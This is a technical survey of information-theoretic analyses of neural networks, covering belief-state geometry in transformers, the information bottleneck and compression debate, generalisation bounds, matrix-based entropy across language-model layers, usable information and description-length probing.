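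*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how transformers update beliefs. Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, while attention combines information from all earlier positions at once. In a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3, attention added a separate correction for each earlier token, as if the others were unknown. For one version of Mess3, each step further back multiplied a token's weight by 0.55. These corrections produced a fractal that differed from the correct one, and the rest of the layer then transformed it into nearly the correct shape.

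Some sources can be predicted from a short list of numbers, although any hidden Markov model of them would need infinitely many states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on such sources, including one derived from a mathematical model of a single quantum bit. In each case the networks learned the short list, which fitted their activations better than an approximation based on the last three tokens. Although the networks run on ordinary computers, their activations can take a nearly continuous range of values, which a finite set of states cannot.

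Most data have several sources of variation, and tracking them jointly would make belief states very large. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each token combined the outputs of five independent processes. Tracking all combinations of their internal states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. When noise made separate tracking less accurate, the transformers still used about 10 dimensions early in training and added more later. For these data, the belief states and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so the result does not add to the evidence that networks represent more than the next token.

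Tracking processes separately can also take fewer dimensions than tracking them jointly when the processes influence each other. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the actions of two simulated agents that respond to each other. If each agent has three internal states and one agent has three possible actions, their formulas give 26 dimensions for joint tracking and 10 for separate tracking. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This moved the prediction about 98% of the way from the original to the one the new belief implied, although the method did not work for every process.

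### Belief states in large language models

The networks in those experiments were trained and tested on the same source. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave sequences from 40 hidden Markov models to six pretrained language models, the largest with about 9 billion weights. Each sequence was 20,000 letters long, and the models had to infer the source from the letters alone. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. On four representative sources, the largest model then predicted about as well as an ideal predictor that sees only the last 4 to 11 letters.

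For each sequence, Balcells and colleagues fitted a regression to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the other 4,000. The best layer for each source and model gave R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. These values overstate the evidence for belief states, because activations from sequences with no dependence beyond the previous letter often gave high values too. Much of the belief state can be inferred from a few recent letters. The difference in R² between the two kinds of sequence is more informative, and it grew with the difference that theory predicts (a correlation of 0.59 to 0.86). The sources were also chosen for low entropy and distinctive belief states.

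Finding belief states in ordinary text is harder, because nobody knows which internal states to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, for groups of features whose activations form a triangle or a similar shape, and tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of the 3 random groups did.

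Only one of those five, which seemed to represent grammatical person, also scored well when Levinson used the shape to steer the model's output. It scored 0.42, while a random group scored 0.36. The evaluating model could not reliably recognise text from one of the group's three corners. Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary.

### Storage, transfer and synergy

Statistical complexity describes a process as a whole. To locate information within a system, researchers treat each part (a neuron, say) as a series of values over time. *Bits from brains for biologically inspired computing* presents a framework that divides information processing into storage, transfer and modification. Active information storage is the mutual information between a part's own past and its next value:

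storage in X = I(past of X; next value of X).

Active information storage measures only how much a process's past reduces uncertainty about its next step. It is 0.252 bits for both the golden mean process and the even process, although the past of the even process shares 0.918 bits with its entire future.

Transfer entropy is the information that the past of Y adds about the next value of X when the past of X is already known:

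transfer from Y to X = I(past of Y; next value of X | past of X).

If Y is a series of fair coin tosses and X repeats each of them one step later, the transfer from Y to X is 1 bit per step. The storage in X is zero, and so is the transfer from X to Y.

Synergy is information about an output that two inputs provide only in combination. For example, when the output is the exclusive-or of two fair coin tosses, knowing one toss leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each input alone therefore gives 0 bits about the output, while the two together give 1 bit. Redundancy is the opposite case. If both inputs are copies of the output, each gives 1 bit, and together they still give only 1.

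Transfer entropy does not separate synergy from information that Y provides alone. If the next value of X is the exclusive-or of the current values of X and Y, and Y is a series of coin tosses, the transfer entropy from Y to X is 1 bit, although Y alone gives no information about that next value. A full decomposition has four parts: the unique contribution of each input, the redundancy and the synergy. The two single-input mutual informations and the joint one provide only three equations for these four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to define one of the parts separately, and different definitions give different answers.

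In 2012, Joschka Boedecker and colleagues measured information storage and transfer in randomly connected recurrent networks. Both were highest near the transition from stable to chaotic behaviour, where such networks also tend to perform best. In 2017, Kanwal, Grochow and Ay compared several complexity measures in Boltzmann machines, whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their neighbours. Changes in the connections did not affect all the measures the same way.

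Exact calculations of this kind do not scale to modern networks, because even 30 on-off units have more than a billion joint states. The work on large language models avoids this problem by using sources with known belief states or by calculating code lengths from the model's own probabilities.

### Estimation and causal effects

Estimating mutual information by counting how often each combination of values occurs tends to give too high a result. Two unrelated quantities with 16 possible values each share 0 bits, but counts from 1,000 samples give about 0.16 bits on average, because chance patterns in the sample look like a relation. Conditioning on a longer past makes this bias worse, since even ten on-off values have 1,024 possible histories. *Bits from brains* recommends using estimators that do not sort the data into bins and comparing the results with surrogate data to check whether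 a value above zero is only bias. The hidden states of deep layers pose further problems because they have thousands of continuous values.

Using too short a past can also make transfer appear where there is none, or reverse its apparent direction. Suppose X starts with two random bits and repeats them forever, and Y copies X one step later. The current value of Y then always equals the next value of X. Conditioning only on the current value of X therefore gives 1 bit of transfer from Y to X, although Y has no effect on X. Conditioning on the last two values of X reduces the transfer to zero.

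The same example shows that the transfer can be zero even when one variable causes another. X determines every value of Y, and changing X would change Y. But Y also repeats every two steps, so its own last two values predict the next one, and the transfer from X to Y is zero as well.

Transfer can also appear between two parts that do not affect each other. If a third part sends the same random bits to Y after one step and to X after two, then Y predicts X perfectly, and the transfer from Y to X is 1 bit per step. Conditioning on the third part removes this transfer, but only if the researcher has recorded that part.

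In an artificial network, researchers can test for a causal effect by changing a hidden state and observing the output. Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief states at the last ten positions of a sequence. Replacing them in the final third of the layers moved the language models' predictions close to those the new beliefs implied, while random beliefs had no such effect. But changing a belief state usually changes the next-token probabilities it contains, and those alone could explain the shift. A further test changed the beliefs without changing these probabilities. The change carried through to later layers, but it remains unresolved whether it affected predictions beyond the next token.

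## Mutual information between inputs and hidden layers

The experiments on belief states tested whether a hidden layer contained particular information. A more general approach is to measure how many bits a layer shares with the network's input and how many it shares with the correct answer. In 1999, Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck, a standard for judging these two numbers. By this standard, a good representation keeps the information that helps predict the answer and discards the rest of the input.

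Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T a representation of the input, such as the activations of one hidden layer. The best representation minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where I is mutual information and β is the number of bits about the input that one bit about the label is worth.

Suppose X is a playing card and Y is its colour. A representation that keeps the whole card shares 5.7 bits with X and 1 bit with Y. Keeping only the suit reduces the information shared with X to 2 bits, and keeping only the colour reduces it to 1, but both share 1 bit with Y. With β = 3, the objective is 2.7 for the whole card, −1 for the suit and −2 for the colour. It is lowest for the colour, which is therefore the best representation. If β is below 1, each bit about Y lowers the objective by less than the required bit about X raises it, so the best representation keeps nothing.

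The information plane is a graph with I(X; T) on the horizontal axis and I(T; Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer of a network is a point on it, and the point can move during training. A layer computes its activations from the previous layer alone, so by the data processing inequality it cannot have more mutual information with X or Y than the previous layer does.

### Two phases of training

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) used the information plane to follow small networks through training. Each input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns, and the label was yes or no. The rule for the label had a symmetry that divided the patterns into 64 groups, so a layer needed at most 6 of the input's 12 bits of information to identify the group. The input determined the label almost completely, with a mutual information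 of about 0.99 bits.

The networks had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each unit applied the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To calculate mutual information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. They repeated the experiment with 50 random sets of initial weights.

Networks trained on 85% of the patterns went through two phases. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. During the rest of the 10,000 epochs, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the second phase compression and believed it was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

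Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. After about 350 epochs, the average update was much smaller than the variation in updates between batches. They argued that the weights then drifted at random among settings with a low training error, and that this drift removed unnecessary information about the input.

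They also used this theory to explain why additional layers speed up training. If compression time grows exponentially with the number of bits removed, several layers that each remove a few bits can finish much sooner than one layer that removes them all. In their experiments, a network with six hidden layers had all the relevant information at its output within 400 epochs, while a network with one hidden layer still performed poorly after 10,000.

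When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed much of the information about the label. They described this as overfitting largely due to compression, which does not fit the idea that compression prevents overfitting.

### Determinism

With fixed weights, an ordinary network always produces the same activations for the same input. If the 4,096 inputs all produce different activations in a layer, the activations identify the input exactly, so the layer shares log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits with it. Even a layer with one unit can do this, because a single number can take 4,096 different values. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a network of tanh units keeps all the inputs apart for almost every setting of the weights. Apart from rounding by the computer, every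 layer therefore stays at 12 bits on the horizontal axis and 0.99 on the vertical axis before, during and after training.

The mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is typically infinite, because the activation has infinitely many digits and each one gives more information about the input. ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, can be an exception because they give many different inputs the same output.

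The same problem affects language models. If every sequence of 100 random tokens leads to a different hidden state, the hidden state shares all 1,600 bits of the text's entropy (16 per token), whether or not the model uses any of them. If the text is a single repeated token known in advance, the mutual information is zero. Like entropy, mutual information is highest for random text.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized part of the problem. They noted that mutual information cannot distinguish a simple deterministic rule from a complicated one, and proposed adding a little noise. But they calculated the values they plotted by sorting activations into 30 bins, a step that was not part of the network's own computation.

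### Compression produced by bins

A single unit is enough to show how bins can produce apparent compression. Suppose the input is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the unit multiplies it by a weight that grows during training. With 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, each bin is 1/15 wide. For a ReLU unit, suppose the bins cover 0 to 6 and are each 0.06 wide.

| Weight | tanh outputs for inputs 1 and 2 | Binned information, tanh | Binned information, ReLU |
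|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.46 and 0.76 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | 0.995 and 0.99999 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

At the smallest weight, the tanh outputs are so close to zero that the bins separate only positive from negative inputs. At the middle weight, all four outputs are in different bins. At the largest weight, the unit is saturated (its outputs are all close to −1 or 1), and the bins again separate only positive from negative inputs. The binned information rises and then falls, as in the information plane. The true mutual information, however, is 2 bits at every weight, because the four outputs are always different.

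The ReLU unit shows no such fall, although it is the one that actually loses information. It outputs zero for both −2 and −1, so its true mutual information with the input is 1.5 bits.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, analysed a similar unit with a continuous input and found the same pattern. They then repeated the original experiment using Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code. The tanh networks compressed as before, but with ReLU in place of tanh and 100 bins, information about the input increased throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU under a different estimator, which treats each activation as the centre of a small bell curve.

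Saturation could also explain why training slows down during compression. Changing a saturated unit's incoming weights hardly changes its output, so gradient descent makes only small updates to those weights.

*Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed how Saxe and colleagues estimated mutual information, citing the pair's comments in the public review of the Saxe paper. It also reports fitting and compression phases in a network trained on handwritten digits. A 2018 version of Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's original paper, reprinted in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), still describes two distinct phases, with slow compression in each layer.

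The mutual information depends on the assumed bins or noise, so a better estimator would not settle the dispute. Saxe and colleagues illustrate this with linear networks that compute the same function but have different mutual information with their input. If the output of a linear unit follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the researcher adds noise with the same variance to calculate the mutual information, the result is 0.5 bits. Multiplying the weight into the unit by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the result to 3.3 bits. Flatness, as a measure of the weights, also changes under this kind of rescaling.

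### Compression and generalisation

Binned information can fail to predict how well a network generalises, whether or not it equals the true mutual information. In experiments by Saxe and colleagues, ReLU networks generalised well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data continued to compress while they overfitted modestly.

They also studied linear networks, where they could calculate the mutual information exactly after assuming a noise level. Two of these networks did not compress, yet one generalised well and the other overfitted badly. (They attribute the overfitting to having as many examples as inputs, but they report 100 of each for both networks, so one of these numbers may be wrong.) In these experiments, compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

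Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the proposed cause of compression, the randomness of training updates. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no random variation between batches because every update uses all the examples. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The change from large average updates to mostly random ones also occurred in networks that did not compress.

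The theoretical argument also had a gap. Random drift may make the final weights vary widely between training runs, but that does not imply that each trained network discards information about its input. I(X; T) depends on how much uncertainty about the input remains in a single network with fixed weights.

Saxe and colleagues did find a narrower form of compression in a linear network with 30 inputs that affected the answer and 70 that were only noise. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the relevant ones increased. The total also increased, so the information plane showed no compression. The network discarded irrelevant information while it was fitting the labels, rather than in a separate phase.

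### Noisy networks and clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information I(X; T) between the input X and a hidden layer T meaningful by adding noise to the network. They added a small amount of Gaussian noise to every hidden unit's output, both in training and in use. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that this makes I(X; T) a property of the network, whereas earlier studies had binned the outputs or added noise only when measuring it.

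Small amounts of noise hardly changed the networks' performance. On handwritten digits, networks without noise made about 50 errors on the validation images, networks with noise of standard deviation 0.1 made 51, and networks with noise of standard deviation 0.5 made about 2,200. At low noise levels, the hidden layers also resembled those of the networks without noise.

Noise limits how many inputs a layer can distinguish. Goldfeld and colleagues give the example of one tanh unit with the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3, with the first three in one class and the last in another. If the four outputs are far apart compared with the noise, the noisy output identifies the input and carries 2 bits about it. If training moves the first three outputs so close together that the noise hides their differences, the output reveals only the class and carries 0.81 bits, the entropy of a choice with probabilities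 3/4 and 1/4. Mutual information is therefore roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable under the noise.

In larger noisy networks, Goldfeld and colleagues found that I(X; T) fell during training in some cases but not in others. In both cases, I(X; T) changed with how tightly the activations of each class clustered. Classes also formed clusters in networks without noise, where the true mutual information cannot fall in this way. They showed that binned estimates of mutual information measure clustering, so earlier researchers had detected a real change in the hidden layers but wrongly called it compression. Their results provided further evidence that compression may not cause generalisation.

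This approach is difficult to extend to large layers because the number of samples needed for a good estimate can grow exponentially with the number of units. In one experiment, Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million samples, after checking that adding more did not change the result. In theory, they needed 4 billion to guarantee an error below 10% of the plotted range.

### Encoders learned from the training data

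None of these experiments rules out a mathematical guarantee that compressed layers generalise. In 2019, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, it states that

generalisation gap ≤ √( (2^I(X; T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n ).

If I(X; T) is large, removing one bit from the representation lowers the bound about as much as doubling the amount of training data.

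*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) gives a counterexample. The first layers of a network act as an encoder, which turns the input into the representation T. Suppose the task is to divide photographs into two equally common classes, and the encoder has memorised the training set, so that it outputs the correct label for each training photograph and 0 for every other photograph. The rest of the network repeats this output.

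The representation has only two possible values, so it shares at most 1 bit with the input. It also contains all the information about the labels of the training photographs, so it is ideal by the standard of the information bottleneck. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the conjecture would guarantee a generalisation gap of at most about 2 percentage points. The actual gap is close to 50 percentage points, because the network makes no errors on the training photographs and is wrong about half of the new ones.

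The conjecture fails because it treats the encoder as if someone had chosen it before seeing the training data. I(X; T) measures how much of a photograph gets through the encoder, but not how much of the training set went into building it. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, added a term for the second quantity. If φ is the encoder and S the training set, their bound has the form

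generalisation gap ≲ √( (I(X; T | Y) + I(φ; S) + 1) / n ),

where ≲ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

The first term, I(X; T | Y), is the information the representation gives about the input when the label is already known. In Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task, a layer that keeps all 12 bits of the input has about 11 such bits, since 0.99 of the 12 concern the label. Unlike I(X; T), this term can fall to zero without any loss of information about the label.

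The second term, I(φ; S), measures how much the encoder depends on which examples were in the training set. It is zero if the encoder was fixed in advance, for example by training it on other data. The memorising encoder reveals which photographs of one class were in the training set, and specifying those takes far more than 10,000 bits. This makes the fraction under the root greater than 1, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

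When the encoder is fixed, the bound depends on the number of bits a layer shares with the input instead of on 2 raised to that power. This gives a stronger guarantee for layers that share many bits, but it also reduces the benefit of compression. Halving the number of examples needed now requires removing about half of the bits instead of just one.

The factors left out of the formula can depend on how the inputs are distributed. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues describe a distribution with an entropy of only 2 bits for which an error below 1% could require 2¹⁰⁰ examples. This is because a small part of the probability is spread over an enormous number of rare inputs. So a representation with few bits does not guarantee a small gap for any particular amount of data.

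The bound holds for every layer, so the layer where the bound is smallest gives the best guarantee. Counting more layers as part of the encoder increases the encoder's dependence on the training set, but usually leaves less information about the input in the representation. At the output layer, the encoder is the whole network, and the bound depends only on the information the network retains about the training set.

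Kawaguchi and colleagues also dealt with the arbitrary choice of bins. Their bound still holds for binned activations if one adds twice the largest change in loss that binning can cause. Larger bins reduce the measured information but can increase this penalty. If the rest of the network hardly responds to differences between saturated activations, placing them in one bin adds little to the penalty, and the lower value is a legitimate measure of compression.

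### Tests of the added term

To test whether the two terms predict generalisation, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, the batch size and the set of 15,000 training photographs. They estimated the information in each layer by adding noise during the analysis, and used normal distributions to approximate how the trained weights would vary. The table shows how well several estimates correlated with the generalisation gap in loss. The first column of numbers gives the correlation between values, and the second gives the correlation between the networks' rankings.

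| Estimate | Correlation of values | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| I(X; T), averaged over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| I(X; T given Y), smallest over layers | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Information about the training set in the whole network | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Both terms of the bound, smallest sum over layers | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The sum of both terms had the highest correlation in each column. The term for the encoder's dependence on the training set is essential to the proof, but in these ordinary networks, adding it to the average of I(X; T) barely improved the ranking of networks by the size of their gap.

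A second experiment held I(X; T) roughly constant in 216 small networks to see what else affected the generalisation gap. The correlations with the gap were all weak, at 0.38 for I(X; T | Y), 0.02 for the encoder term alone and 0.41 for their sum, with the encoder term rescaled to about the size of I(X; T | Y). Both experiments varied settings, such as the strength of weight decay, that could affect compression and generalisation separately, so the correlations do not show that compression reduced the gap.

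### The bottleneck in current research

Yang and colleagues (2026) build on the corrected version. They prove that the information all the training inputs together share with their representations cannot exceed the information that passes through the encoder once the encoder is known, plus the information the encoder itself contains about those inputs. The second term is at most the description length of the weights, which connects the information bottleneck with the codes for whole networks.

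Later work supports only part of the 2017 account. Some networks go through a separate compression phase during training, but others do not, and the phase can occur without random updates. Compression can contribute to a guarantee of generalisation, but only when combined with a limit on how much the encoder depends on the training data. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe compression as one way to control the generalisation gap, but not a necessary one.

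The claim that trained layers come close to the best possible trade-off between information about the input and information about the label is harder to assess. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby based it on binned activations, and without the bins all the layers of a deterministic tanh network would be at the same point in the information plane.

The information bottleneck is better justified as a training method for noisy networks, because the information passing through a noisy layer is finite and training can limit it directly. The PHi layer, which Herrmann and colleagues use to measure new information in hidden states, contains such a bottleneck. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues summarise a 2018 argument by Amjad and Geiger, who attributed the improvements from such methods to side effects of the approximations that make training feasible, so better results don't prove the theory. For networks without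 noise, an alternative is to count only usable information, the part that a stated class of predictors can extract from a layer.

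## Entropy and usable information in representations

In a network without noise, the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer is usually either infinite or the same at every layer, so it cannot show how the layers transform the input. Matrix-based entropy and usable information stay finite and can change from layer to layer. Matrix-based entropy measures how widely a set of hidden states spreads over different directions. Usable information measures how well a chosen type of predictor can recover a particular fact from a hidden state.

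### Matrix-based entropy

Ordinary entropy requires a probability distribution, which is hard to estimate for hidden states made of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (2012) proposes a substitute that requires only the similarities between samples. *Robust and Fast Measure of Information via Low-rank Representation* (2022) gives the general definition, which works with many similarity measures. Work on language models mostly uses the inner product, which is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in two hidden states.

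The inner products of N hidden states form a table with N rows and N columns. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, show how much of the hidden states' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of them all gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1. The entropy is

S = −p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂ − …

If four directions have equal shares of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, equivalent to about 1.2 equally used directions. The maximum entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the number of hidden states or the number of values in each, whichever is smaller. For 30 tokens with hidden states of 768 values, the maximum is about 4.9 bits.

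Despite its name, the matrix-based entropy S is not the number of bits needed to describe the hidden states. If 4,096 equally likely inputs each lead to a different hidden state on the same line through the origin, the states carry 12 bits about the input, but S is zero.

S does not measure an amount of computation either. A table that assigned an unrelated random vector to every token would have nearly the highest possible entropy without computing anything, while a long calculation might end in a single number stored along one direction, which would give low entropy. Like flatness, S changes when units are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function the same. If two units have equal shares, multiplying one unit's output by 10 lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.08.

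### Entropy across the layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) measured this entropy at every layer of several language models. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that process text from left to right; BERT, a transformer that processes the whole text at once; and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The paper also tested each layer's hidden states on 32 tasks, such as sorting customer questions by topic and grouping similar articles. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average improvement was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

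In Pythia, the entropy of the hidden states within a text fell sharply in the middle layers and then rose. This dip grew during training and was deeper in larger models. BERT's entropy stayed high across its layers, and Mamba's changed less than Pythia's. A transformer trained to predict images patch by patch showed a similar dip, while four other image models did not. Skean and colleagues concluded that predicting the next item makes a network filter its input in the middle layers.

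The relation between entropy and performance is less clear than the summary by Skean and colleagues suggests. For Pythia-410M, they report strong associations between performance and all their measures, but their statistic does not show whether an association is positive or negative. The rank correlations in the appendix are negative for every measure except InfoNCE, so lower entropy went with better performance in this model. Both could depend on depth, since entropy was lowest and performance highest near the middle of the network.

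Elsewhere, Skean and colleagues treat high entropy as desirable. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained further on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning had higher entropy than the original, which they interpret as a sign that it keeps more context. They also present a theorem that connects higher entropy with hidden states that change little when the text changes slightly. However, the proof uses Shannon entropy, and the paper describes the matrix-based value only as analogous. The two can differ widely, as in the example of 4,096 hidden states on one line.

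Skean and colleagues also measured how entropy changed when they altered ordinary text. Replacing words with repeats of other words from the same text lowered the entropy in the middle layers, while replacing them with random tokens raised it, mostly in the first few layers. A measure of computation should give low values for repetition, as entropy did, but it should not give higher values for noise.

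### The effect of a single token

Much of the dip comes from one hidden state. Language models often read a special marker at the start of each text. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 7,500 school mathematics problems and found that the length of the marker's hidden state vector grows by a factor of up to 1,000 or even 10,000 at the layers where the entropy drops.

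A calculation shows why this lowers the entropy. Suppose a text has 101 hidden states of length 1, all at right angles. The entropy is log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. If the first hidden state grows to a length of 100 and the others stay the same, its share of the total squared length becomes 99%, and the entropy falls to 0.15 bits. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a general upper limit on the entropy that falls as the largest hidden state grows. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the measured values were almost equal to this limit.

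They then tested the explanation by removing the contribution that makes the marker's hidden state grow. In Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Some other models enlarge the marker's hidden state in several stages, and in those the dip in entropy disappeared only when the researchers removed the contribution at every stage.

In Pythia-410M, the drop in entropy always began at layer 5, whatever the text, so it is not a response to the difficulty of a particular input. It also does not show that the network has discarded information about the other tokens. Comparisons of entropy between models should at least state whether the calculation includes the marker. Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote both papers, but the second gives a much more specific cause for the drop.

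The best layer also depends on the task. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states, accuracy was highest between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the network. But when they applied the model's own output layer to earlier hidden states, the next-token prediction loss kept falling with depth, from over 13 bits per token in the early layers to between 3.3 and 4.6 at the end. Removing the large hidden state showed what lowers the entropy, but it did not show that low entropy makes the middle layers better for classification.

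A different estimate of entropy gives a different profile. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates entropy in a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion weights by comparing hidden states at the same position across 262,144 texts, rather than hidden states within one text. This entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens until it reached a limit. It was higher in deeper layers, where it also took more tokens to level off. The paper interprets the limit as a fixed capacity for context at each layer. The entropy of a layer is therefore defined only once one specifies which hidden states to compare and how.

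### Usable information

Neither estimate of entropy refers to anything the hidden states are about. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start instead with a target Y and a class of predictors V, such as all linear classifiers. The predictors in V may use an input X or ignore it. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average code length for Y that any predictor in V achieves with X, and H_V(Y) the lowest without it. The usable information is

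I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Usable information can't be negative, because a predictor that gains nothing from X can ignore it. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with errors of a fixed width, usable information is proportional to R², the measure of fit in the experiments on belief states. Those experiments therefore measured how much information about the belief state a linear predictor could use.

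Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with an intercepted, encrypted message. Suppose half of an opponent's messages order an attack. Someone with the public key and unlimited time could decrypt any message, so the encrypted text has 1 bit of mutual information with whether the message orders an attack. The usable information is close to zero for any predictor that can read ordinary language but cannot break the encryption. Time-bounded entropy also accounts for an observer's limited computing power, but it applies to a whole dataset instead of a chosen target.

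Decrypting the message raises the usable information from about 0 bits to 1. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase for mutual information, but usable information can increase because predictors in a limited class may be unable to decrypt the message themselves. A neural network's layers can help a simple predictor in the same way. Suppose a hidden layer contains two random bits, and the label is 1 if they differ. A linear classifier cannot achieve a lower average log loss than guessing, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer adds a unit that is 1 when the bits differ, the same kind of classifier can extract the full bit. The mutual information with the label is 1 bit at both layers.

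Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of the predictor class V and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n examples. A larger class can capture more complicated relations but needs more data. With deep networks, training may also fail to find the best predictor in the class, which makes the estimate of H_V(Y | X) too high.

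The increase in usable information from one layer to the next is closer to a measure of computation than matrix-based entropy is, because it shows how much easier the network has made it to predict a target. But it depends on the choice of target and predictors, and it can miss much of a layer's computation if that computation is unrelated to the target.

### Scoring probes by code length

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's hidden states while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers commonly report the probe's accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang (2019) object in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful probe may learn the task even if the hidden states do not represent the property in any special way. To test for this, they assign a random label to each distinct word and train the same kind of probe to predict these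 labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels.

Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to encode the labels. They used a prequential code, which trains the probe on growing portions of the data, and a variational code, which encodes the probe's noisy weights. Both code lengths reflect the effort of learning the task as well as the quality of the final predictions.

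The first experiment used ELMo, an early language model with a layer of fixed word vectors and two layers that take context into account. The probe predicted the part of speech of about 950,000 words, with 45 possible labels. The table gives prequential code lengths in kilobits for real and random labels.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Code length, real | Code length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
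| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

With the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, because a random label depends only on the word, while the real part of speech also depends on context ("love" can be a noun or a verb). The code was still shorter for the real labels, because the probe needed many more examples to learn the random ones. The variational code was also shorter for the real labels, and its training procedure removed unnecessary units from the probe. For the word vectors, the probe's two hidden layers kept 33 and 49 units for the real labels, compared with 214 and 137 for the random ones.

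Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Of ten probe designs tested on the word vectors, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real labels. Changing the random seed could change which of the first two layers ranked higher by accuracy, but not by code length. Blier and Ollivier had found that variational codes were much longer than prequential ones for image labels. Voita and Titov found that the two were close in length, possibly because they used a different variational method.

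The difference between results on real and random labels depends as much on the labels as on the hidden states. If a text has 40,000 distinct words and each is assigned a random label with 4 bits of entropy, any code needs about 160 kilobits to specify the labels, however good the hidden states are. Comparing different networks on the same labels is more informative.

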